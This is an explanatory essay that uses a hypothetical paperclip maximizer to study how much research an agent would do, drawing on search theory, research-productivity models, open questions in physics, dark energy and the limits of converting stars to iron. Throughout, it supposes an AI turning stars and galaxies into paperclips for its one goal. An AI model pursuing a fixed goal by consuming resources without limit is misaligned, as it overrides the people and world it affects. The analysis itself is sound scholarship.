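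Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price", which is the size of prize in hand that would make opening that box just barely worthwhile. If there are no delays, the reservation price *z* of a box with fee *c* satisfies

*c* = Σ P(*x*) × (*x* − *z*)

where the sum runs over the prizes *x* that are larger than *z*. The right side is the expected gain over a prize of *z*. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price, and should stop when her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every box that is still closed. In other words, she searches as long as the expected gain over her best find so far exceeds the cost.

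The rule can favor a project that looks worse. In Weitzman's example, a research department has two ideas for a cheaper way to make a product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has only a 20% chance of saving anything, but would then save 240. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. Even so, the department should develop omega first, for an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the department doesn't need alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. (Without interest, the reservation prices would be 140 for omega and 70 for alpha.)

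Only the prizes above a box's reservation price affect that price, so the box's bad outcomes don't affect the order of search. Weitzman concludes that unlikely ideas with high payoffs are prime candidates for early investigation. This suggests that a paperclip maximizer would do much of its most speculative science near the beginning. Later, it would investigate the less promising ideas that remained, and these would have to improve on the better method it had by then.

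Weitzman lists many things that the model leaves out. Pandora learns nothing about one box from opening another, cannot abandon a project halfway, never finds new boxes, and collects her prize only after the search is over. Some of these omissions matter a great deal here. A machine that made paperclips while it searched would have less and less matter left to use a better method on, so it should stop searching sooner than the rule implies. A discovery that opened a new field would add boxes and could restart a search that had ended.

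The rule also assumes that Pandora knows how good her best prize is. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (He 2025) considers an agent that can judge its current option only by comparing it with another. Such an agent may explore an alternative that it expects to reject, because the comparison could show that its current option is worse than it thought. For this reason, a machine that was unsure how much material its factories wasted might build one with a different design, even if it didn't expect the new design to be better.

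### How the best possibilities decide the length of the search

The number of stars the search uses depends mainly on how common very good methods are. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, treats research as a series of random draws from a fixed collection of possible techniques. A technique is useful only if it is better than all the earlier ones. The tenth draw has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the *I*th draw has a 1/*I* chance. The expected number of records after *I* draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*I*, or about ln *I* + 0.58. Ten billion draws would produce about 24 records on average, and 10^20 draws only about 47.

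These figures don't depend on how the quality of the techniques is distributed, but the size of the improvements does. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) works out how the distribution affects the best of *K* draws. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, each record halves the remaining gap to the maximum on average, which again gives the ceiling curve. If the tail of the distribution is exponential, each extra unit of quality makes a technique rarer by the same factor. Each record then adds the same amount on average, and the best find grows with the logarithm of *K*. If the tail follows a Pareto distribution, each doubling of quality makes a technique rarer by the same factor. Each record then raises quality by the same percentage on average, and the best find grows as a power of *K*.

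Each of the three curves of return therefore corresponds to a different belief about the best undiscovered techniques. Breakthroughs would become rarer at the same rate under all three, so a machine could not conclude from a long wait between breakthroughs that it was near a ceiling. It would have to check whether the breakthroughs were also getting smaller.

Kortum's model was an attempt to explain why research employment in the United States rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant (Kortum 1997, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*). A Pareto tail would explain this, because a growing number of researchers would find records at a steady rate, each a similar percentage improvement. The 1994 paper notes that estimates of the power, which corresponds to *g* in the model above, are generally below 0.1. If that held for a paperclip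 maximizer, its research share would be below 9%.

But even a Pareto tail doesn't keep research going forever in this model. Kortum notes in a footnote that if the population and its skills stop growing, eventually nobody chooses to do research. Each new record takes more draws than the last, and only a growing economy can raise the value of a record enough to justify the extra draws. A paperclip maximizer with a finite stock of resources resembles the economy that has stopped growing. Even with trillions of stars to use for research, it could reach a point where the next record wasn't worth the search.

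Jones shows that the results change if ideas are combinations of other ideas. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *n* ingredients, there are 2^*n* possible recipes. Most will be useless, but each new ingredient doubles the number. If researchers could evaluate every recipe, the best one would improve in proportion to the number of ingredients, even if the distribution of recipe quality had an exponential tail.

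Suppose the machine needed one star to study each ingredient and all the recipes that it made possible. With an exponential tail, the returns would be proportional to research, which is the power law with *g* = 1, so the machine would spend half its stock on research. With a ceiling, each ingredient would halve the remaining gap to the ceiling, and the machine would stop after only about 66 stars. Being better at research could therefore make the research share much larger or much smaller, depending on whether there was a ceiling. This is a demanding assumption because 67 ingredients make more than 10^20 recipes, and the machine would need theories good enough to judge nearly all of them without a trial.

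An agent with good theories could also predict where the best techniques lie, instead of drawing blindly as these models assume. It would find those techniques earlier, and its returns would then fall faster than the models suggest. But Kortum points out that a success might create general knowledge that improves the whole collection of undiscovered techniques, which his model leaves out. Returns would then fall more slowly, at least for a time.

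### Stopping too early

An agent that follows the best possible strategy can still end up with the wrong method. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed this for a shop that doesn't know which of two prices would earn more. The shop learns from its customers' purchases and values present profits more than later ones. Even if it always makes the best decision given what it knows, it has some chance of settling permanently on the worse price.

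For example, a machine might have a familiar method that succeeds half the time and a new method that succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal chances. It can learn which only by using the new method. It gives each trial's output a fixed fraction, called its discount factor, of the value it gave the previous trial's. The best strategy is to use the new method until failures outnumber successes by some margin *k*, and then return to the familiar method for good. If the new method is better, the chance that the machine will ever abandon it is (1/4)^*k*.

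| Discount factor | Margin of failures at which the machine gives up | Chance of giving up a better method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

For example, when the new method has failed two more times than it has succeeded, there is only a 1 in 17 chance that it is better. At a discount factor of 0.9, the machine expects to lose more than it gains from further trials, so it is right to give up on the new method. But once it returns to the familiar method, it learns nothing more about the new one, so it never finds out if the new method is in fact better.

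A more patient machine makes this mistake less often, but it can still make it as long as it discounts the future at all. Jacko points out that Rothschild's result depends on discounting. Kelly showed in 1981 that a learner with unlimited time and no preference for early payouts is certain to identify the better lever eventually.

Even if a paperclip maximizer didn't discount the future, it would have a limited number of trials, because each trial uses part of its stock. If each trial in this example used one star, the machine could reasonably wait for a margin of about 33 failures, and the chance of missing the better method would be around one in 10^20. If each trial used 1% of the stock, the chance would be roughly 2%. The machine is therefore most likely to miss a better method when it can test that method only on an enormous scale. An agent that kept retesting every method forever, as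 some standard algorithms do, would make fewer paperclips on average than one that was willing to stop.

The machine's starting beliefs can matter more than its luck. Suppose it began by giving the new method only a 1% chance of being the better one. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would never try the new method, even if that method was better. At 0.999, it would try the new method, but if that method was better, it would still abandon it about one time in 16.

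## How much physics is left, and whether a manufacturer would need it

Whether the returns to research have a ceiling depends partly on physics, because an undiscovered law of nature might give a paperclip maximizer a much better way to use its matter, or more matter to use. "The end of physics" can mean that scientists will one day know all the basic laws, that the remaining unknowns will take too many resources to test, or that the remaining unknowns no longer matter for making things. A paperclip maximizer would stop doing basic physics if any one of these came true.

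### Whether the list of laws can be finished

The best-known prediction that physics can be finished comes from *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, a speech the American physicist Albert Michelson gave at the University of Chicago in 1894. Michelson thought it probable that most of the grand underlying principles were already firmly established, and he cited an unnamed physicist who expected future truths to turn up in "the sixth place of decimals". He also warned that it is never safe to rule out new marvels, but people who quote the speech often omit this.

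Within three years physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and within eleven they had the first quantum theory and special relativity. Michelson was more accurate about where discoveries would come from. In 1903 he wrote that pushing measurements to extremes almost surely leads to new facts and laws, and NIST, the American standards institute, traces quantum mechanics to careful measurements of radiation from hot objects.

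The new laws mattered a great deal to manufacturers. An engineer in 1894 who wanted energy from hydrogen would have planned to burn it. Fusing the same hydrogen into helium releases more than four million times as much energy, but nobody knew then that this was possible. A paperclip maximizer that had stopped doing physics in 1894 would have missed nearly all the energy it could get from its hydrogen.

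Stephen Hawking made a similar prediction and later withdrew it. In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in April 1980, he asked how likely physicists were to find a complete unified theory by the end of the century, as he recalls in *The Theory of Everything*. As the century closed, he conceded that they would not quite make it. In *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) doubted that a finite set of principles could describe the universe at all.

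Hawking's doubts began with M-theory, the leading candidate for a unified theory, which is a collection of theories that each work only under certain conditions. He then drew an analogy with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent, finite set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Gödel's proof uses a statement that refers to itself. Physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe, so a theory of the universe also refers to itself, and he expected it to be incomplete too. He added that storing a model takes energy, and too much information in one place would collapse into a black hole, which limits how detailed any model can be.

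These arguments are stronger evidence that prediction has limits than that there are infinitely many physical laws. The rules of John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit into a few lines, but no general method can determine whether a given pattern will eventually die out. Someone could know every rule and still have endless questions about what the rules imply.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that explanation has no end. In his view, knowledge grows by guessing and criticizing guesses, and every good explanation raises new problems. Even a complete theory of particles would leave people asking why those laws hold rather than others. Nobody can know the content of a future discovery in advance, so we can't rule out that there will be more.

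Even if Deutsch is right about this, that doesn't give a paperclip maximizer a reason to keep doing physics. The explanation of why the laws of nature take the form they do could be extremely deep and still not change how any factory runs. Deutsch also holds that people can bring about any physical change that the laws of nature permit, once they have the right knowledge. That claim is compatible with a ceiling on output, because the laws themselves would still set a limit.

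Hawking thought the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and of all the forces except gravity, would be adequate for all practical purposes for at least another hundred years. He also said that practical reasons had never driven the search for a complete theory. A paperclip maximizer would have only practical reasons to search for one.

### When testing costs too much

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that scientific discoveries will never run out but will become more and more expensive. Researchers soon find most of what each generation of instruments can reveal. The next generation has to reach higher energies, lower temperatures or fainter signals, and costs many times as much. Rescher concluded that the number of first-rate results grows only with the logarithm of the total amount of research.

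If a science has produced a million papers, Rescher's law (with logarithms to base 10) gives it six first-rate results. By a hundred million papers it will have eight, so a hundredfold increase in papers adds only two. If the number of merely important results grows with the square root of the total, as in a related version of the law, it rises from 1,000 to 10,000. A science could therefore look productive when it had almost stopped making first-rate discoveries.

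Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's law on publications in nineteenth-century physics and mathematics. It held except in the early phases of each discipline, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. The returns also fluctuated widely, which suggests progress comes in cycles. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gives a theoretical argument for a similar law. If a field contains many unrelated problems whose difficulty varies enormously, each doubling of resources should solve roughly the same number of them.

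It is less clear how much of the rise in research effort is due to nature rather than to how humans do research. The OECD reports that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the research effort behind each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip had grown nearly twentyfold. Slate Star Codex, Alexander's earlier blog, lists several competing explanations for trends of this kind: a few geniuses may make most of the progress while extra researchers add little, universities may waste their researchers' time on grant applications, or earlier scientists may have already made the easy discoveries. Only the last would apply to a paperclip maximizer, so the research effort it needs might grow more slowly than it has for humans.

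If Rescher's law held for the machine, most of its stock of 10^20 stars would add little to science. On the generous estimate used earlier, a single star like the Sun would supply more than 10^20 times the energy of all human science so far, which is about twenty tenfold increases. Going from one star to the whole stock would add another twenty. With energy as the measure of research, the first star would therefore yield roughly as many first-rate discoveries as all the others together.

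Rescher's law is about how important results are to science. The machine, however, would value results for their effect on output, and a first-rate scientific result might have none. Under logarithmic returns to output, the machine would spend about 2% of its stock on research.

John Horgan, a science journalist, was gloomier in *The End of Science* (1996). He argued that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries, such as evolution, quantum mechanics and the expansion of the universe, and that most of the remaining work was filling in details. He borrowed the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of discovering the basic laws to discovering America, which can happen only once. Horgan predicted that theorists who wanted to go further would end up doing "ironic science", his term for speculation that no experiment can check.

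Critics replied that Michelson had sounded just as confident. John Maddox, a former editor of *Nature*, answered with *What Remains to Be Discovered* (1998), a survey of open questions. In the same year, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which hardly anyone had expected. That is awkward for Horgan, though a defender could say that it added to the existing picture of an expanding universe without replacing it. Horgan did better on unified theories of physics. He won a $1,000 bet, made in 2002 with the physicist Michio Kaku, that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for work on string theory or another unified theory.

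A paperclip maximizer would have no use for ironic science, because choosing between two theories that make the same predictions about everything it could ever do cannot change its decisions. But the machine could do far more than people can. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) says experiments will probably never settle the ultimate nature of quantum gravity. Testing it directly would mean colliding particles at about a quadrillion times the energy they reach in the Large Hadron Collider. At 100 million volts per meter, a straight accelerator would have to be about 13,000 light-years long, but if each meter had a mass of one metric ton, its total mass would be less than twice the Moon's.

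This doesn't prove the machine could do the experiment. Particles at such energies are tiny targets, and focusing the beams tightly enough for the particles to collide might be far harder than building the accelerator. Still, an agent with 10^20 stars could have enough resources for a test that is hopeless for people, so the machine would need some reason other than a lack of resources to skip it.

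### Carroll's case that the useful laws are known

The physicist Sean Carroll makes the best argument that a manufacturer can do without new laws. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. These laws are the Standard Model and Einstein's theory of gravity, which together he calls the Core Theory.

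The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Quantum field theory describes the world in terms of fields that fill space. What people call particles are vibrations in these fields, and forces also come from fields.
2. A theory of this kind can be accurate at low energies even if nobody knows what happens at high ones, because unknown heavy particles have only small effects at low energy. Physicists call it an effective field theory.
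3. Such a theory includes a statement of where it applies. Below a certain energy it should work, and above that energy something new may appear.
4. Experiments have tested the Core Theory far beyond everyday conditions. A chemical reaction involves a few electronvolts per molecule and a nuclear reaction involves millions, whereas the Large Hadron Collider reaches more than ten trillion.
5. A new particle that affected ordinary matter would already have appeared in these experiments, unless it was too heavy to make.
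6. A new force that affected ordinary matter would also have appeared, unless its range was too short to matter.

Step 5 depends on a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, the same interaction allows an electron and its antiparticle to annihilate and produce the unknown particle along with its antiparticle. The strength of one process determines the strength of the other. Physicists have collided electrons with their antiparticles in huge numbers, so they would have found any light particle that bounces off electrons at a noticeable rate. A light particle that interacts too weakly to have been found would also pass through factories with almost no effect. A heavy particle might interact strongly, but heavy particles usually decay almost at once, and everyday processes don't have the energy to make more.

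In step 6, the range of a force depends on the mass of the particle that carries it. If that particle were about as heavy as the heaviest ones known, the force would reach less than a hundredth of the width of a proton, which is much too short to affect how atoms combine. A lighter carrier would give the force a longer range, and physicists look for such forces by measuring the attraction between weights in the laboratory. They have ruled out any new force between ordinary weights that is as strong as gravity and has a range longer than about a twentieth of a millimeter. Gravity between laboratory weights is itself far too weak to be useful in manufacturing.

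*Gravitons and Pions* points out that physicists have a quantum theory of gravity that works at ordinary energies. The theory fails at extreme energies, and nobody has a complete one, but that failure doesn't affect anything in a factory.

This also explains why Michelson's mistake doesn't count directly against Carroll. In 1894 physicists couldn't explain why atoms are stable, why the elements form a periodic table or what keeps the Sun hot. These gaps involved ordinary matter, so it was reasonable to hope that filling them would be useful. The gaps Carroll admits mostly concern places like the centers of black holes. According to Carroll, the last discovery in basic physics to find a use in technology was the pion, in 1947. Doctors later tried using this short-lived particle to treat tumors.

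### Objections to Carroll

A paperclip maximizer would not be confined to everyday conditions. Carroll deliberately leaves out neutron stars, black holes, dark matter and dark energy, but a machine dismantling a billion galaxies would have to deal with all of them. Even on Earth, some collisions exceed the energies that colliders have tested. A reader commenting on *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, a post on Carroll's blog Preposterous Universe, asked about high-energy cosmic rays. The most energetic of these strike the atmosphere in collisions about fifty times as energetic as those at the Large Hadron Collider. Such collisions are too rare to affect daily life, but the machine could create similar conditions wherever they were useful.

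A particle that could affect ordinary matter might also have no effect only because none are around. The muon, a heavy relative of the electron, lasts about two millionths of a second. In that time a single muon can make more than a hundred pairs of hydrogen nuclei fuse, though making muons currently takes more energy than this fusion releases. Some theories predict magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole, which would be far too heavy for any human collider to produce. In some of these theories, a monopole could make one proton after another decay without being used up. Carroll's argument allows such particles to exist as long as they don't affect everyday life, but a machine that could make or find a few monopoles might be able to use them indefinitely.

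The argument also assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework, and Carroll accepts that the argument would fail if it isn't. One reason to doubt this assumption is that a straightforward estimate of the energy of empty space from effective field theory exceeds the observed value by a factor that physicists often put at 10^120. But this error shows up only in the expansion of the universe, and the same theory gives extremely accurate answers in the laboratory.

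Finally, knowing the laws of physics is different from knowing what can be built with them. Hawking notes that the known equations govern all of chemistry and biology in principle, but that nobody can solve them for a human brain because it contains too many particles. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a family of ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. Nobody had predicted this from the known laws, even though it required no new ones. If Carroll is right, the machine would have little use for new laws of ordinary matter, but it would still need to do a great deal of research on materials and engineering.

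### Questions that could change the plan

At least three open questions in basic physics could still affect a machine that wanted to convert as much matter as possible.

One open question is what dark matter is made of. Astronomers detect it only by its gravity. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, puts it at 26.8% of the universe's matter and energy, compared with 4.9% for ordinary matter. That is more than five times as much, so the machine would have far more raw material if it could use dark matter. Carroll's argument suggests this would be difficult because, whatever dark matter is, it interacts so weakly with ordinary matter that ordinary tools would pass straight through it.

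Another is whether protons decay. Several theories predict that they eventually do, which would slowly destroy all ordinary matter. Physicists have looked for this since the 1990s with Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector, a tank holding 50,000 metric tons of water, and haven't seen it. For the decay they consider most likely, this result implies that a proton's average lifetime is above 10^34 years. If the lifetime were exactly 10^34 years and production took a trillion years, the machine would lose one part in 10^22 of its stock, or about a hundredth of one star. Proton decay would matter to production only if the machine could speed it up and use the energy, though it would matter more if the paperclips had to last.

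The third question is whether dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. The answer affects how much matter the machine can ever reach.

### How dark energy sets the size of the stock

If dark energy is constant, a probe launched today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. This limit is the reason for assuming a finite stock. The edge of the reachable region moves inward by one light-year every year, so with a stock of 10^20 stars, the machine would lose about 18 billion stars for each year it waited.

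Until recently, most data fitted constant dark energy. In March 2025, *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) reported evidence that dark energy may be weakening. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. By measuring how large this separation appears at different distances from Earth, astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times. The paper did this with more than 14 million galaxies and quasars mapped by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona.

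Their results alone fit constant dark energy well. Combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, they favor changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 500 times. Adding data on exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which collection of stars the team used.

The evidence has since weakened. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, report that recalibrating the exploding stars used for the 4.2 sigma figure reduced it to about 3.2. They then combined two of the main collections into one of 2,884 exploding stars and found a 3.3 sigma preference for changing dark energy. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, gave it only weak support. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026),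 which leaves out the microwave background, finds 2.3 sigma. Schilling quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as very convinced by DESI's result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team's interpretation is wrong.

For a paperclip maximizer, the difference could be enormous. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If *w* is exactly −1, the density stays the same as space expands. Camilleri and colleagues estimate that *w* is now about −0.86 and rising. If it stayed at −0.86, the density of dark energy would fall by about a quarter each time the universe doubled in size. Putting their estimates into the standard equations for an expanding universe gives three possible futures:

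| Future of dark energy | Present distance of the farthest reachable galaxies | Reachable volume |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (*w* = −1) | 16.5 billion light-years | 1 |
| *w* stays at −0.86 | 21 billion light-years | about 2 |
| *w* keeps rising along the fitted line | no limit | no limit |

In the last case, the expansion would stop accelerating in about ten billion years, and dark energy would then fade away. The remaining matter would slow the expansion without ever stopping it, so a probe could eventually reach any galaxy. This is an extreme extrapolation, because the fitted line is a convenient summary of the past and nothing in the data shows that it will continue. Schilling also mentions a more remote possibility in which the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. That would bring distant matter closer, but it would also limit the time available for production.

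If the machine's reach were unlimited, its stock would not be finite, as assumed. On the simplest ceiling curve, its total research would then grow without limit as it reached more galaxies, while the share of its stock used for research would fall toward zero. The wording of its goal determines how even a small chance of endless production would affect its plans.

The value-of-information formula can estimate the value of knowing whether dark energy is constant. Suppose the stock is only the 10^20 stars within the limit for constant dark energy, and fast probes use up 1% of it as fuel. Slow probes use almost none, but they miss 10% of the stock if dark energy is constant and nothing if it fades. A machine that is 70% sure that dark energy is constant expects to end up with 99% of the stock if it sends fast probes and 93% if it sends slow ones, so it sends fast ones. If it knew the answer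 beforehand, it would expect 99.3%. The information is therefore worth 0.3% of the stock, or 3 × 10^17 stars, and building better telescopes would use up a tiny fraction of that.

On these figures, the machine could wait more than ten million years for the answer before launching its probes, but it would have little reason to, since it could send fast probes first and change the later ones if the evidence changed.

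The machine would therefore have good reason to do much more cosmology than people have done, but most of that need would end once more precision no longer changed how it sent its probes. It might then keep only a few telescopes running in case dark energy changed.

### Why endless mathematics creates no demand

Mathematics is more plausibly endless than physics. Hawking said that Gödel's theorem guaranteed mathematicians a job forever. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns in nineteenth-century mathematics when counting new formulas, theorems and axioms rather than first-rate contributors. An agent that valued theorems instead of paperclips would never run out of them.

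But a theorem is useful to the machine only if knowing it would change what the machine does. The machine could calculate digits of π forever, but it would gain nothing after about the first forty, which are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom.

Hawking's own example shows how practical questions can avoid unproved mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Someone with a particular even number of wooden blocks can check whether they divide into two piles of prime size by trying the possibilities, without proving the conjecture. The machine would only ever have a finite number of blocks, so it could do the same.

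Some mathematics would be valuable, such as a faster way to schedule a billion factories or simulate an alloy. The machine would want that mathematics to improve its engineering, so its demand would fall as the possible improvements ran out. Mathematics can also end a search. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. A manufacturer that packed spheres this way could stop looking for a denser arrangement.

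The machine could stop looking for better ways to make paperclips once it expected that searching further would leave it with fewer paperclips. It wouldn't first have to prove that its method was the best possible, which Gödel's theorem suggests it might be unable to prove. For example, no general procedure can find the shortest computer program that does a given job.

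## How far the conversion of matter can be improved

Even if a paperclip maximizer had no use for new laws of nature, it would still have to work out how to turn stars into paperclips. Suppose its goal calls for ordinary one-gram steel paperclips. (It could make more if they were smaller, but the goal's wording might not allow that.) Steel is nearly all iron, so the number of paperclips depends on how much iron the maximizer can get.

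### Where the iron would come from

The easiest iron to reach is in planets. The Earth is about a third iron by mass, enough for about 2 × 10^27 paperclips. The Sun is only about 0.13% iron, but it is so much heavier that it contains about 1,350 times as much iron as the Earth. To get at this iron, the machine would have to lift the Sun's matter out against the Sun's gravity. That would take up to about 6 × 10^41 joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 million years.

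The machine could then fuse the star's other elements into iron. Hydrogen and helium make up about 98% of the Sun. Iron has one of the most tightly bound nuclei, so lighter elements release energy when they fuse into it. The Sun's mixture would lose about 0.7% of its mass in the process, and the rest would become iron, about 760 times as much as the Sun contains now. Fusion would release about 2,000 times as much energy as it took to dismantle the star, so the machine would have enough power.

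Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, argues that a world devoted to paperclips would be full of science. Its inhabitants would need better mining, interplanetary missions and new sources of energy, and they might wonder whether they could fuse lighter elements into iron economically. This would probably take a vast amount of engineering, but the machine would need to solve each problem only once, and the best solution to fusion can't be much better than a process that already occurs in nature. In one kind of supernova, a dense stellar remnant called a white dwarf explodes. On the figures used in *Cosmic abundance of iron* (2023), the white dwarf has a mass of 1.4 Suns and turns about 0.6 of a Sun, or 43% of its mass, into iron. A machine that matched this could improve its yield by a factor of 2.3 at most.

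The machine could gain more by collecting matter from outside the stars, which contain only about 7% of ordinary matter. Gas inside galaxies accounts for roughly another 7%, and gas between galaxies for the remaining 86%. If the machine could fuse all ordinary matter, it would have about 14 times as much iron as it could make from the stars alone.

Hardly any of this gas is iron already. Supernovae make iron as radioactive nickel, which gives off gamma rays as it decays into iron. If the universe contained much iron, satellites would have measured a brighter background of gamma rays than they did. *Cosmic abundance of iron* concludes from this that the average fraction of iron in ordinary matter is less than 15% of the Sun's, and probably about 10%. *Supernova progenitors and iron density evolution from SN rate evolution measurements* (2008) also arrived at 10%, by estimating how many supernovae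 have exploded. Iron therefore makes up about 0.013% of ordinary matter, and fusing the rest into iron would increase the supply about 7,600 times.

The gas between galaxies is so thin that, at its average density, a metric ton of it fills a cube about 14 million kilometers on each side, or ten times the diameter of the Sun. Ord (2021) warns in *The Edges of Our Universe* that this gas may be impossible to use.

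If the machine could also turn dark matter into iron, the total would grow by another factor of 6.4, based on the densities in *Planck 2018 results. VI. Cosmological parameters* (2018). Ord calculates that dark matter and intergalactic gas together make up 98% of all matter, so the amount the machine could use is very uncertain.

The table adds up these steps for each Sun-like star, assuming one Earth-like planet per star and including each star's share of the gas and dark matter.

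| Source of iron | One-gram paperclips per star | Gain over the previous step | Largest gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining the planet | 2 × 10^27 | – | about 94 million times |
| Extracting the star's own iron | 3 × 10^30 | 1,350 times | about 70,000 times |
| Fusing the rest of the star | 2 × 10^33 | 760 times | 91 times |
| Adding the gas outside stars | 3 × 10^34 | 14 times | 6.4 times |
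| Adding dark matter | 2 × 10^35 | 6.4 times | less than 1% |

The last 1% is the mass that fusion turns into energy. The machine couldn't simply turn the energy back into iron, because every process that physicists have observed makes matter and antimatter from energy in equal amounts. Dark energy may be a much larger source of energy, since Ord points out that the usable amount would grow without limit as the universe expanded. But to make paperclips from it, the machine would have to extract the energy and avoid making the antimatter, and known physics offers no practical way to do either.

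The amount of research could depend greatly on whether the machine can use gas and dark matter. Under the power law considered earlier, research takes up about 9% of the stock only if conversion can still improve nearly eightyfold after the first star's worth of research. Suppose the machine has learned to fuse whole stars by then. If it can also use gas and dark matter, a further 91-fold improvement is possible, which is enough. If it can use the gas but not the dark matter, conversion will reach its limit after about 4 × 10^11 stars of research, or four billionths of the stock. If it can use neither, almost no further improvement is possible.

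The number of available stars matters less. According to the EA Forum, Bostrom estimated that humanity could reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars, while Ord puts the number in the reachable region at 10^21 to 10^23. On the simplest ceiling curve, even 10^23 stars would raise the research budget only about thirtyfold.

### Technologies that can't get any better

Bostrom includes "technological perfection" among the aims that almost any intelligent agent would share. By better technology he means a more efficient way to turn given inputs into whatever the agent values. He adds that the agent must weigh the benefits of a technology against what it would take to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with what the agent already has. The agent would therefore stop somewhat short of perfection. For example, an agent that values iron would keep its old factories if a new method would produce 0.5% more iron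 but refitting the factories would use up 1% of the remaining matter.

Magnus Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?* considers what would happen after the development of "end-state technologies", which nobody can improve any further in practice. These might include the best possible computers, materials, spacecraft and methods of precise manufacturing. Vinding thinks such a future has perhaps more than a 10% chance of happening, because agents with all kinds of goals want efficient tools. Different civilizations would probably end up with similar machines, though they might run different algorithms on them and still want to learn about one another.

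Some of these limits may be close. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach its physical limit within about 250 years. In another essay, Vinding writes that most machines and energy technologies already run at 15 to 40% of the greatest efficiency physics allows, so they could become at most 2.5 to 7 times as efficient.

One objection is that physics may allow far more progress than we now think. Vinding replies that people would eventually discover this potential and then use it up too. This is a reasonable argument that technology has some limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is near. In 1894, before anyone knew of fusion, an engineer would have greatly underestimated the energy available from hydrogen. An equally large mistake about iron today could completely change how much research is worth doing.

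*The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) also presents a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy doubles about every 15 years. If it continued to do so for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy equal to that of 10^140 people living at today's standard. Even after 3,000 years, each atom would have to support one person.

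Paperclip production would hit this limit sooner. A one-gram paperclip contains about 10^22 iron atoms, each with 56 protons and neutrons. A machine that started with one paperclip and doubled its total every 15 years would use up the galaxy in about 2,300 years, ignoring the time needed to cross it. A billion more galaxies would last only another 450 years.

Vinding credits Caspar Oesterheld with the objection that past predictions of limits to growth were often wrong because inventors found ways around the limits. Vinding replies that those predictions relied on questionable assumptions about food and natural resources, whereas the current ones rely on well-tested physical laws. Vinding still doesn't rule out faster-than-light travel or energy from an unknown source, and notes that the true limits could also be far lower than estimated.

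Another objection is that value may depend on how matter is arranged, and there are vastly more possible arrangements than atoms. A Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. Vinding answers that people pay for the actual arrangement of things and place no value on the number of possible arrangements. The objection is even weaker for a paperclip maximizer, whose goal depends on the number of objects.

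### Engines, motors and solar cells

Some human technologies have already come close to a physical limit. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about half a percent of the heat from its coal into useful work. The best gas-fired power stations now reach about 64%. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that no heat engine can be more efficient than

1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot)

where both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. If the gas enters at 1,600 °C and the surroundings are at 15 °C, the limit is 85%. Three centuries of engineering have therefore improved heat engines more than a hundredfold, but at these temperatures engineers can add only about another third. They could raise the limit slightly by finding materials that withstand hotter gas. Large electric motors have even less room to improve, as the best ones already turn about 99% of their electricity into motion.

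Solar cells are a more complicated case because their theoretical limit depends on their design. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical one in 1954, with an efficiency of about 6%. By 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi had reached 27.8% with silicon, for which the theoretical limit is about 29.4%. This limit applies only to cells with a single layer of silicon. LONGi added a layer of perovskite on top of the silicon to make better use of blue and green light, and reached almost 35%. No single-layer cell of any material can reach that efficiency in ordinary sunlight. In theory, a cell with infinitely many layers under concentrated light could reach about 87%.

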